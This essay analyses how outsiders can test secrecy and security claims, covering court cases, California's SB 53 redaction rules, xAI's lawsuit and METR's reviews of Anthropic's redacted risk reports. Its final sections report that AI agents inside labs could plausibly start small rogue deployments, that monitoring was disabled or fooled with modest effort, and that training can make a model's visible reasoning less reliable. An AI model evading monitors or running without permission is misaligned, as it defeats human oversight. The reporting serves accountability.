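Sagar himself relies on leaks, which he calls "bitter medicine". He thinks an official may leak a secret to reveal an abuse of public authority if the evidence is clear, the danger to the public is not disproportionate, and the disclosure is as limited as possible. He adds that the official should normally do so openly. A mechanic could give a reporter the page about the skipped inspection and leave out any details of the radar. But a skipped inspection may be only a mistake, so the mechanic would have a better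 case if the air force had lied about it.

### Arguments for broader secrecy

Defenders of broad secrecy often rely on the mosaic theory, which holds that pieces of information that are harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. Suppose the accident report mentions a bent radar antenna rod five centimetres long. Many simple antennas are about half as long as the radio waves they send, so an engineer could infer a wavelength of about ten centimetres and a frequency near three gigahertz, even if the air force had blacked out the frequency.

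The FBI tested the idea in an exercise called Operation Mosaic, which FBI director William Webster described in 1982. According to FindLaw's *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*, he reported that people could identify sensitive sources by combining harmless released records with other releases or with what they already knew. The FBI had an interest in the result of its own test, but the effect is plausible. The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a fact about the world. Disputes arise when agencies use it to argue for withholding information.

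In 1980 the activist Morton Halperin sued for the names and fees of lawyers the CIA had hired. The CIA replied that an analyst could infer the size of a secret operation from its legal bill, and a court accepted this. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of researchers who worked on its MKULTRA experiments. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought that foreign governments could learn about a project even from the public journals its researchers used, and that judges had "little or no background" in intelligence work, according to FindLaw.

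Some of those names deserved protection because many researchers had not known that the CIA was paying them. But the same argument could also protect people who knowingly took part in abuse.

An agency could use the mosaic theory to withhold anything if it only had to say that some dangerous combination might exist. A report with 100 harmless details contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody could prove all of them safe. An agency should therefore have to tell a judge what secret a detail would help reveal, and how. It may not know which other details an enemy has, but it can usually explain how this one would help. The air force could do this for the antenna rod but not for the skipped inspection.

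Another argument is that explaining a refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose the air force has investigated ten crashes, only one of which involved a secret radar. If it says "no secret equipment" about nine of them and declines to answer about the tenth, everyone will know which plane carried the radar. It therefore has to decline to answer about all ten. According to Lawfare, a judge let the FBI withhold some notes on how it had handled earlier records requests for similar reasons, but required it to justify each withholding case by case.

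This argument holds while the existence of something is secret. It is much weaker once the facts are public, and it does not justify refusing to give a judge a private explanation. Without those limits, officials could use it to hide any crime they have not yet admitted. Poland's government, for example, refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory.

Defenders also argue that elected officials should decide what to keep secret, because voters can remove them but not a judge or a leaker. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court stressed that Congress had made the head of the CIA responsible for protecting intelligence sources. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project by arguing that survival is a democracy's most basic task. An elected government fighting a world war could hardly have held a public debate on whether to build the atomic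 bomb.

The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska replies in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that a rule allowing secrecy in emergencies tends to expand, because each new threat becomes a reason to lower the standard. In 2012, for instance, the British government used a veto reserved for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, who oversees public access to records, observed that such minutes would by definition always seem exceptional.

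Mokrosinska allows that citizens may later be glad that officials kept a secret, as many were about the Manhattan Project, but she denies that this gives officials the authority to do it again. Her standard is severe, since a government would have no advance permission for secrecy it might need to survive. But she is right that relying on elected officials is not enough, because voters cannot remove a minister over a failure they have never heard of. An elected government can reasonably decide that radar frequencies should stay secret, but a minister who cut a maintenance budget should not decide whether the public learns that an inspection was skipped.

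## How can outsiders test a secrecy claim without seeing the secret?

The surest test of a secrecy claim is for someone independent to read the withheld pages and compare them with the harm the institution describes. Outsiders usually cannot do this, but they can watch how the institution behaves, since people who fear a disclosure tend to act differently from people who cite the danger as a pretext.

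### Six signs

A sign is evidence of a pretext only if it is more common among pretextual claims than among honest ones. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

The timing of a secrecy claim is often the easiest part to check. A danger that exists today usually existed before anyone asked for the document, so an official who believed in it should have marked the file or warned colleagues. In *Reynolds*, the Air Force claimed a military secret only after a judge had rejected its first reason for withholding an accident report. A late claim can still be honest if the danger is new or a lawyer overlooked it.

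People who fear a disclosure take precautions, such as locking up copies, warning those at risk and changing plans that have leaked. The Transportation Security Administration took no such precautions when it texted its air marshals' schedule changes to ordinary phones. Burdensome precautions are better evidence than easy ones, since an institution that is only pretending has little reason to take them. But an institution that fails to take precautions may just be careless.

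Another sign is selective release. If an agency publishes secrets that flatter it and withholds similar ones that don't, it is probably not deciding on the basis of danger alone. The CIA gave journalists classified information to support its claim that its interrogations worked, while keeping the rest of the programme secret. This test only works if the published and withheld facts are similar, because a photograph of a missile may be harmless to release even if revealing the missile's range would be dangerous.

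Outsiders can also check whether officials are withholding more than the stated harm would justify. For example, the need to protect a radar's frequency doesn't explain hiding a skipped engine inspection. But withholding too much is better evidence of overclassification than of a cover-up, because cautious officials do it too.

Outsiders can check whether the information already appears in newspapers, court files or foreign governments' statements. If an adversary already has it, secrecy keeps it only from the public. Official confirmation may still do harm, as the Supreme Court accepted for the CIA prison in Poland, but the institution should then explain what confirmation would add to what is already known.

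Finally, outsiders can check whether an institution refuses to let a trusted reviewer see the material. A judge or cleared inspector is unlikely to publish a weapon's design and could independently confirm a sound claim, so a refusal is some evidence against the claim. It is weaker evidence if the institution objects on principle, as the government did in 1950, or if the reviewer has leaked before.

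Outsiders can consider what an adversary knows mainly to judge whether disclosure would do harm. The timing of a secrecy claim and the selective release of information mainly suggest whether preventing harm is the institution's real reason for secrecy. An institution can have both a real concern and a bad motive, as Bayer did.

### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

In August 2026 a federal judge used several of these signs to test a security claim. The government had made the claim to punish a critic, not to hide a document, and it filed its full record of the decision publicly. The judge's method still applies to secrecy claims, because in both kinds of case a court must decide whether officials believe in the danger they describe.

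Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and two days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. He relied on a law about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system.

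Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful and that the reasons given for it appeared to be a pretext. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relies heavily on dates. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic and had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

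The technical reason then changed. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. On 17 March he swore that its leaders were reasonably likely to do something of the kind. A second declaration a week later left out this claim and covered only the risk from future updates. Anthropic had presented undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon helps test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so that risk cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out one supplier.

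Officials also did not act as if they feared sabotage. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. On 4 March, two days after calling the company hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. It would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software, or to be close to signing a contract with one. The threat alone proves little, though, because a government can need a product and still distrust its maker.

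The punishment was much wider than the stated danger. The law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon's rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote this assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

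The government argued that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about risk. It said it had lost trust in Anthropic because of the contract dispute, because Claude had refused some prompts at a federal health agency, and because an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. It also said that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, and that the continued negotiations showed the dispute was not about speech. Lin answered that officials had probably been willing to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public.

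Lin's case against the sabotage claim is strong. Her finding that officials were punishing speech is less certain, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon at almost the same time. Hegseth might have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused without criticising the Pentagon.

An appeals court read the motive differently. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation Hegseth had made under a 2018 purchasing law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The judges noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. They found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on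 regulating AI.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and it did not have to find that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product.

The second designation therefore still stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, as it had already appealed her preliminary order in March. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering all its options, which could include seeking review by the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court.

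### The leaked Afghan data

A secrecy claim is hardest to test when disclosure could get people killed and secrecy also protects an institution from criticism. In early 2022, someone working for the British government accidentally released data on Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. The file covered more than 33,000 applicants, according to a summary of the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025). Many had worked with the British before the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

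In August 2023 the Ministry of Defence learned that part of the data had appeared on Facebook, and it soon asked a court to forbid disclosure of the leak. On 1 September the judge went further than the ministry had asked and granted a superinjunction, which also forbade anyone to reveal that the order existed. It applied to the whole world and was reportedly the first of its kind, according to ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case*.

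Mr Justice Chamberlain kept the superinjunction in place that November. The ministry had told him that the Taliban might not know about the leak, that publicity could lead them to obtain the data, and that they might then kill or injure thousands of people. He also saw that the secrecy had created what he called a "scrutiny vacuum", in which ministers were deciding whom to rescue while Parliament, the press and most of the Afghans concerned knew nothing about it.

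Chamberlain had better ways of checking the claim than the judges in *Reynolds*. Special advocates, lawyers who may see secret evidence but cannot discuss it with those they represent, argued for the media in closed hearings. In spring 2024 a ministry witness answered questions from them and the media's own lawyers. Chamberlain then decided to lift the order. The government had offered relocation to about 20,000 people at a cost of several billion pounds, and he thought it wrong in principle to keep a decision of that size from public debate. He found that secrecy probably helped those 20,000 on balance, but was likely to harm the larger group whom Britain did not plan to move, because they could not take precautions against a danger they did not know about.

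The Court of Appeal reversed Chamberlain's decision in July 2024, fearing that publicity would make the Taliban almost certain to get the data. The government later asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had taken no part in the earlier decisions, to review the relocation policy. In June 2025 he concluded that the file was "unlikely to substantially change an individual's existing exposure", because so much other data was already available. Chamberlain then lifted the superinjunction on 15 July 2025 and replaced it with a narrower order protecting the personal details.

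Little of this suggests the ministry invented the danger, since it had not originally asked for a superinjunction and the government was spending billions to move people to safety. But a sincere claim can still protect an institution from criticism. Afghan Paper's *شکایت حقوقی قربانیان افغان نشت اطلاعات بریتانیا* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the relocation unit had 18 other data breaches in the 21 months after the leak. Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee blamed "prolonged secrecy, weak accountability" and "inadequate challenge" for turning the leak into a wider failure of government.

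Rimmer's conclusion does not prove that the ministry's first assessment was unreasonable in 2023, and some people dispute that the danger was small. Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) reports that academics have linked 49 deaths to the leak, although its headline calls the deaths confirmed.

The Afghans on the list had almost no chance to challenge the Rimmer review. Special advocates for several of them asked permission to tell their clients' ordinary lawyers about the leak before the order ended. Chamberlain (2025), in *Ministry of Defence and Global Media and Others*, refused, because telling people in Afghanistan might alert the Taliban and a proper hearing would mean a long delay. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that any of the Afghans could overturn the review.

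The case also shows a limit of outside review. For almost two years, judges could read the evidence and question a witness, but they relied on the ministry to estimate the danger. After someone who had not been involved in the original decisions made a new estimate, the ministry agreed that the order should end.

### How far should one sign move an observer?

Suppose that 10% of an agency's disputed secrecy claims are pretextual. The numbers here are invented, since nobody has measured the true share. Suppose also that in 60% of pretextual claims and 20% of honest ones, the agency gives its security reason only after another reason has failed. A late security reason is then three times as common among pretextual claims as among honest ones, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 3.

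Out of 1,000 disputed claims, 100 are pretextual and 60 of those have a late reason. Of the 900 honest claims, 180 do. An observer who sees a late reason is looking at one of 240 claims, of which 60, or 25%, are pretextual. The same calculation is quicker with odds:

1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or one pretextual claim for every three honest ones.

A fair observer should therefore raise the estimated chance that the claim is dishonest from 10% to 25%. That is a large increase, but the claim is still probably honest. If the agency gave its reason promptly, the observer should instead lower the estimate to about 5%.

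The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The last column of the table uses much stronger evidence, such as a dated email in which an official dismisses the danger.

| Assumed share of pretextual claims | After a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 | After a sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

Two people who start at 1% and 50% can both reason correctly about a late reason and still disagree about the claim.

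Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but often weaker than they seem, because the signs can share a cause. Two unrelated signs that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a probability of 10% to 50%. But a hurried lawyer may make a claim that is both late and too broad. If breadth has a ratio of only 1.2 once the observer knows that the claim was late, the two signs together raise the probability from 10% to 29%.

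The calculation also treats every claim as either honest or a pretext. When an institution has mixed motives, an observer has to ask separately whether the danger is real and whether the institution is hiding something.

### The signs in three cases

| Sign | *Reynolds* | Bayer | Afghan data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the reason late? | Yes, a judge had rejected another reason | Yes, investigators had begun asking about the chemical | No, the ministry went to court soon after finding the Facebook post |
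| Did the institution act as if the danger were real? | Doubtful, since nobody has found that it classified earlier B-29 engine fires | Doubtful, since it marked the papers only during the inquiry | Yes, the government paid to relocate thousands |
| Did it release only flattering facts? | Partly, since it assured a contractor about safety but withheld the report | No clear sign | No clear sign |
| Was the withholding too wide? | Yes, it covered the whole report | Yes, it covered any mention of equipment for two chemicals | Yes by 2024, in Chamberlain's view, but the Court of Appeal disagreed |
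| Did adversaries already know? | They could have read about the secret mission, but not the equipment's design | They could have known about the chemical, but perhaps not the plant's layout | Unclear in 2023, but Rimmer later found that much similar data was available |
| Did it refuse a trusted reviewer? | Yes, it refused the judge | No, it gave investigators the papers but tried to limit what they could say publicly | No, judges and special advocates saw the evidence, but Parliament could not debate it |

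Counting the signs would give a misleading ranking. *Reynolds* has the most, but nobody has proved that the Air Force lied. Bayer has fewer, yet its chief executive admitted that the company wanted to prevent a public debate.

The table also relies on hindsight. In 1950 the widows' lawyer could see that the claim was late and that the Air Force had refused the judge, but he could not read the Air Force's letter to the contractor. Almost nobody could apply any of the signs to the Afghan case before July 2025, because the superinjunction hid the existence of the claim.

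### How an institution could game the signs

An institution that knows outsiders check whether a security reason was added late can put a security warning on every document from the start. It can release a few mildly embarrassing pages to look even-handed, or put a real secret in the same paragraph as an account of its own mistake so that even a narrow redaction covers both. It can also take easy precautions, such as locking a file in a safe, to make an invented danger look real.

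An institution can also manipulate a review by choosing a friendly reviewer, showing that person only part of the file, or forbidding any public disagreement. The same questions about who chooses the reviewer and what the reviewer can see arise when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviews developers' redactions.

Once institutions adapt, a sign of pretext becomes weaker evidence. If only 30% of pretextual claims in the earlier example came with a late reason, instead of 60%, seeing one would raise an observer's estimate that the claim is pretextual from 10% to about 14%. A prompt reason would also be less reassuring, because more dishonest institutions would have prepared one.

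Some evidence is harder to arrange in advance. Few institutions would spend billions of pounds to support a pretext, though a government spends public money and may not be deterred by the cost. A court or legislature can choose the reviewer itself and demand the complete file. Outsiders can also look for dated records that the institution does not control. For example, Anthropic had a copy of Michael's friendly email because he had sent it to the company's chief executive.

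## Do AI developers use security claims to limit outside oversight?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold both secrets that spies and rivals want and the best evidence of how dangerous their models are, often in the same documents. No public evidence shows that a developer has made a false security claim to hide a failing. But California's main law on frontier AI lets the companies decide what to redact, and outside reviewers read the redacted passages only when a company invites them.

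### What developers need to protect

A developer's most valuable secret is a model's weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards against misuse, and the developer could never get the copy back. Training methods are easier to steal, because an engineer can send a rival an idea in a short email and save the rival months of experiments.

Thefts of AI secrets do happen. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI while secretly working with technology companies in China. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic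 said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from Claude that they could use to train their own models.

None of these cases involved stolen weights, and xAI and Anthropic were describing their own losses. The startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems in 2026 but, by Anthropic's account, did not reach the company's weights. But a developer that has seen such cases has good reason to restrict who can read about its training methods and security systems.

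Security concerns do not justify withholding everything in a safety report. A spy gains little from learning that a model cheated in a tenth of its tests, but a step-by-step account of how it evaded a monitor could help an attacker.

Developers also have commercial reasons for withholding information, and they sometimes cite these alongside security reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on its GPT-4 model that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. The safety claim was not a pretext, since OpenAI had stated both reasons, but readers could not tell from the report alone which one mattered more.

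### Models that only employees use

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test it and compare the results with the company's claims. If only employees use the model, outsiders can't test it and may not know that it exists, which makes it close to what Pozen calls a deep secret. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often months before releasing them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses that the US government announced in December 2026.

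California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets different rules for models a developer releases and models it keeps in-house. The law's text, listed in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not trigger this requirement. For in-house models, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

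These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only state employees with a specific need to know may see them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, but under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights, even an unreleased model's, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. From January 2027 the office will report on incidents every year, without naming the companies.

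### Who checks a redaction under SB 53?

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their employees use. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years.

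The redaction rule does not specify who may read that text. Developers do not have to send it to anyone, and no official has to approve a redaction or review it afterwards. The Attorney General, who enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, could presumably demand the text in a lawsuit. But someone would first have to suspect, from the company's own description alone, that a redaction was improper.

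A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This rule limits what the developer can say in place of the missing passage, but doesn't require it to publish the passage.

Two weeks before California enacted SB 53, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral student at Yale Law School, compared it with similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025). Hattingh criticised all four for letting developers redact whatever they thought necessary to protect trade secrets, with no process for contesting a redaction.

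He described two ways this could go wrong. First, a company might hide a genuine trade secret that the public needs to know. If it invented an efficient safety test that a rival could copy after hearing the basic idea, it could lawfully black out the whole test, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Second, a company might hide something only arguably a trade secret because it would rather not discuss it. The legal definition is broad enough to cover failed experiments, business plans and even the fact that a model has reached a certain capability. Courts usually settle whether something qualifies only after somebody sues.

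The other three states' bills would have let the state attorney general ask for the full text, but did not say what should happen next. The Michigan and Illinois bills would also have required a yearly outside audit. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to challenge the developer's trade-secret claims.

He proposed barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. He also proposed requiring developers to submit their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend a redaction or suggest another way to give the public the same information. Regulators of hazardous chemicals already use a similar process.

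Developers have a reasonable case against going much further. Their methods are expensive to develop, competitors can use them as soon as they become public, and Hattingh agrees that the law should protect these methods. A state office that held every developer's unredacted documents would also attract spies. Hattingh's plan lets the company make the first decision about each redaction, which he argues keeps the burden small.

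The table applies his public-interest exception to three invented passages.

| Passage in a safety framework | Ground the developer might cite | Result with Hattingh's exception |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped a promised test because it was slow | Trade secret, if rivals could learn from the schedule | Published, because readers need it to judge how the company manages risk |
| The exact recipe for filtering training data | Trade secret | Probably secret, because a general description would be enough |
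| A flaw that lets a model switch off its monitor | Cybersecurity | Secret, because the exception covers only trade secrets |

The exception does not apply to redactions made for security. A developer that could no longer call the skipped test a trade secret might instead say that describing it would help attackers, much as the Air Force changed its reason in *Reynolds*. The attorney general would need the power to challenge security redactions too, and enough technical help to judge them.

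Hattingh wanted states to act early because of how courts treat trade secrets. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Whether it does depends partly on whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a state law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, partly because tobacco companies had always been allowed to keep them secret. If states let AI developers redact freely for years, the developers could later make the same argument.

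### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

One developer is already testing how much disclosure a state can require. Another California law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering where the data came from, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, and how the company processed it. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries.

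xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that California is taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and failing to explain clearly what it must disclose.

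Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts xAI's property argument. The company may well have a secret technique for choosing data, but it could say that it filters its data without revealing how. To show that the law simply seizes its property, xAI would have to prove that the summary itself gives away a secret, and two competitors have published such summaries.

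xAI also has a more modest argument, that the law damages the value of its secrets too much to be fair. Here a court would weigh the harm to the company against the public's interest and ask what xAI could have expected when it developed its methods. Hattingh concedes some points to xAI. The public's need for the information is less obvious than its need to know what is in food, and a regulator could perhaps receive the details in confidence. The law also covers models released since 2022, and a company cannot go back and decide not to have sold them in California.

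Federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026 (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In its appeal, xAI called that decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). On 18 November, the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse it. The court had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), so California could still enforce the law.

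The free-speech argument could have much wider effects than the property argument. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. Bernal used an intermediate test, which asks whether the state has a valid interest in the information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that asks for a more relaxed test for laws that give consumers accurate information about products. If the court chose strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, developers could use the ruling to attack SB 53. However, a lawyer supporting California told Transformer he expected the state to win.

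xAI's lawsuit is about commercial secrets and free speech, not security. But if it won a broad ruling, developers might not need to cite security at all when they refused to publish something.

### What METR found behind the redactions

The testing organisation METR has read passages that Anthropic blacked out of its own safety reports. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it examined the full text of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR judged the redactions by four criteria:

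- **Scope:** how much the company had removed, and what kind of information it was.
- **Justification:** whether the published reasons were right.
- **Balance:** whether the company's legitimate interests outweighed the public's interest in the passage.
- **Materiality:** whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with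 little harm.

This is good evidence that the five redactions were not hiding a scandal, but weaker evidence that the public got everything it needed, because a company can also leave information out of a report. METR did not assess whether the report should have included facts that Anthropic had shared only in private messages. One of these facts was that there were methodological problems with an experiment measuring how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. As a result, METR worried slightly less about the model, but slightly more that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

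METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had applied the same criteria to an earlier report and found its redactions justified. The redacted passages described how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their data, and other technical details. Only a few mattered to METR's conclusions. These included an estimate of how much more computation had gone into the new model than its predecessor, which helped show that its abilities had not jumped unexpectedly. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this information for the public, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

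METR found a more serious problem by asking questions than by reviewing the redactions. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. If training rewards the model for making that reasoning look harmless, the reasoning becomes a less reliable warning. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer appears to have been an honest mistake, but it might have gone uncorrected if no outsider had asked about it.

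The pilot review also relied heavily on trust. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and it could not directly verify the figures on computation. A developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so.

In May 2026 METR published a broader report on risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had given it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents in these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its existing monitoring software with modest effort. Anthropic did not cite security as a reason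 to keep that general finding from the public.

A review by invitation still depends on the companies. Secure AI Now notes that any of them could have left the May project without the public learning that it had taken part. Only four companies did take part, and each could redact the appendix about itself. The group wants Congress to make such reviews compulsory. The terms have also varied from one review to the next:

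| Review | What the company could do | What it removed from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact the review or veto its publication | Details of how training had changed, from one minor point |
| Misalignment risks, October 2026 | Redact the review or veto its publication | Nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

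Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they expected different terms for future work. In its account of the November terms, METR mentions a right to redact but no veto, yet Anthropic removed far more from that review.

### The redactions of November 2026

The November review concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems help to build their successors much faster, safety researchers and governments have less time to respond. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

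Readers can see little of the evidence behind that figure. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the passages held "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

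That reason could be commercial, since Anthropic would lose customers if competitors caught up. It could also be about safety, since a faster race would leave every developer less time for testing. An outsider can't tell the two motives apart, because both would lead Anthropic to hide the same pages. The usual signs of a pretext do not help much either, because the company let a trusted reviewer read the evidence and allowed the reviewer to tell the public that it had been withheld.

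The November review also raised doubts about Anthropic's statement, in its public August report, that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

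METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but made the company sound more certain than it was about a question that mattered a great deal to outsiders. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have published that phrase without revealing anything about its methods. The public learned how the public and private versions differed about three months later, and only because Anthropic had let METR read the private one.

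METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's earlier assessment of the same risk, from February 2026, but found the published evidence inadequate. Here too, redactions were not the main problem. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Should companies develop advanced AI in secret?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies treated security as an afterthought. He expected the Chinese government to try to steal their model weights and training methods, and wanted protections close to those of a secret military programme, including isolated data centres, strict vetting of employees and help from US intelligence agencies. He thought this would make AI safer as well as keep America ahead. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend months examining a dangerous model,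 but it may feel unable to slow down if a rival has just stolen its work.

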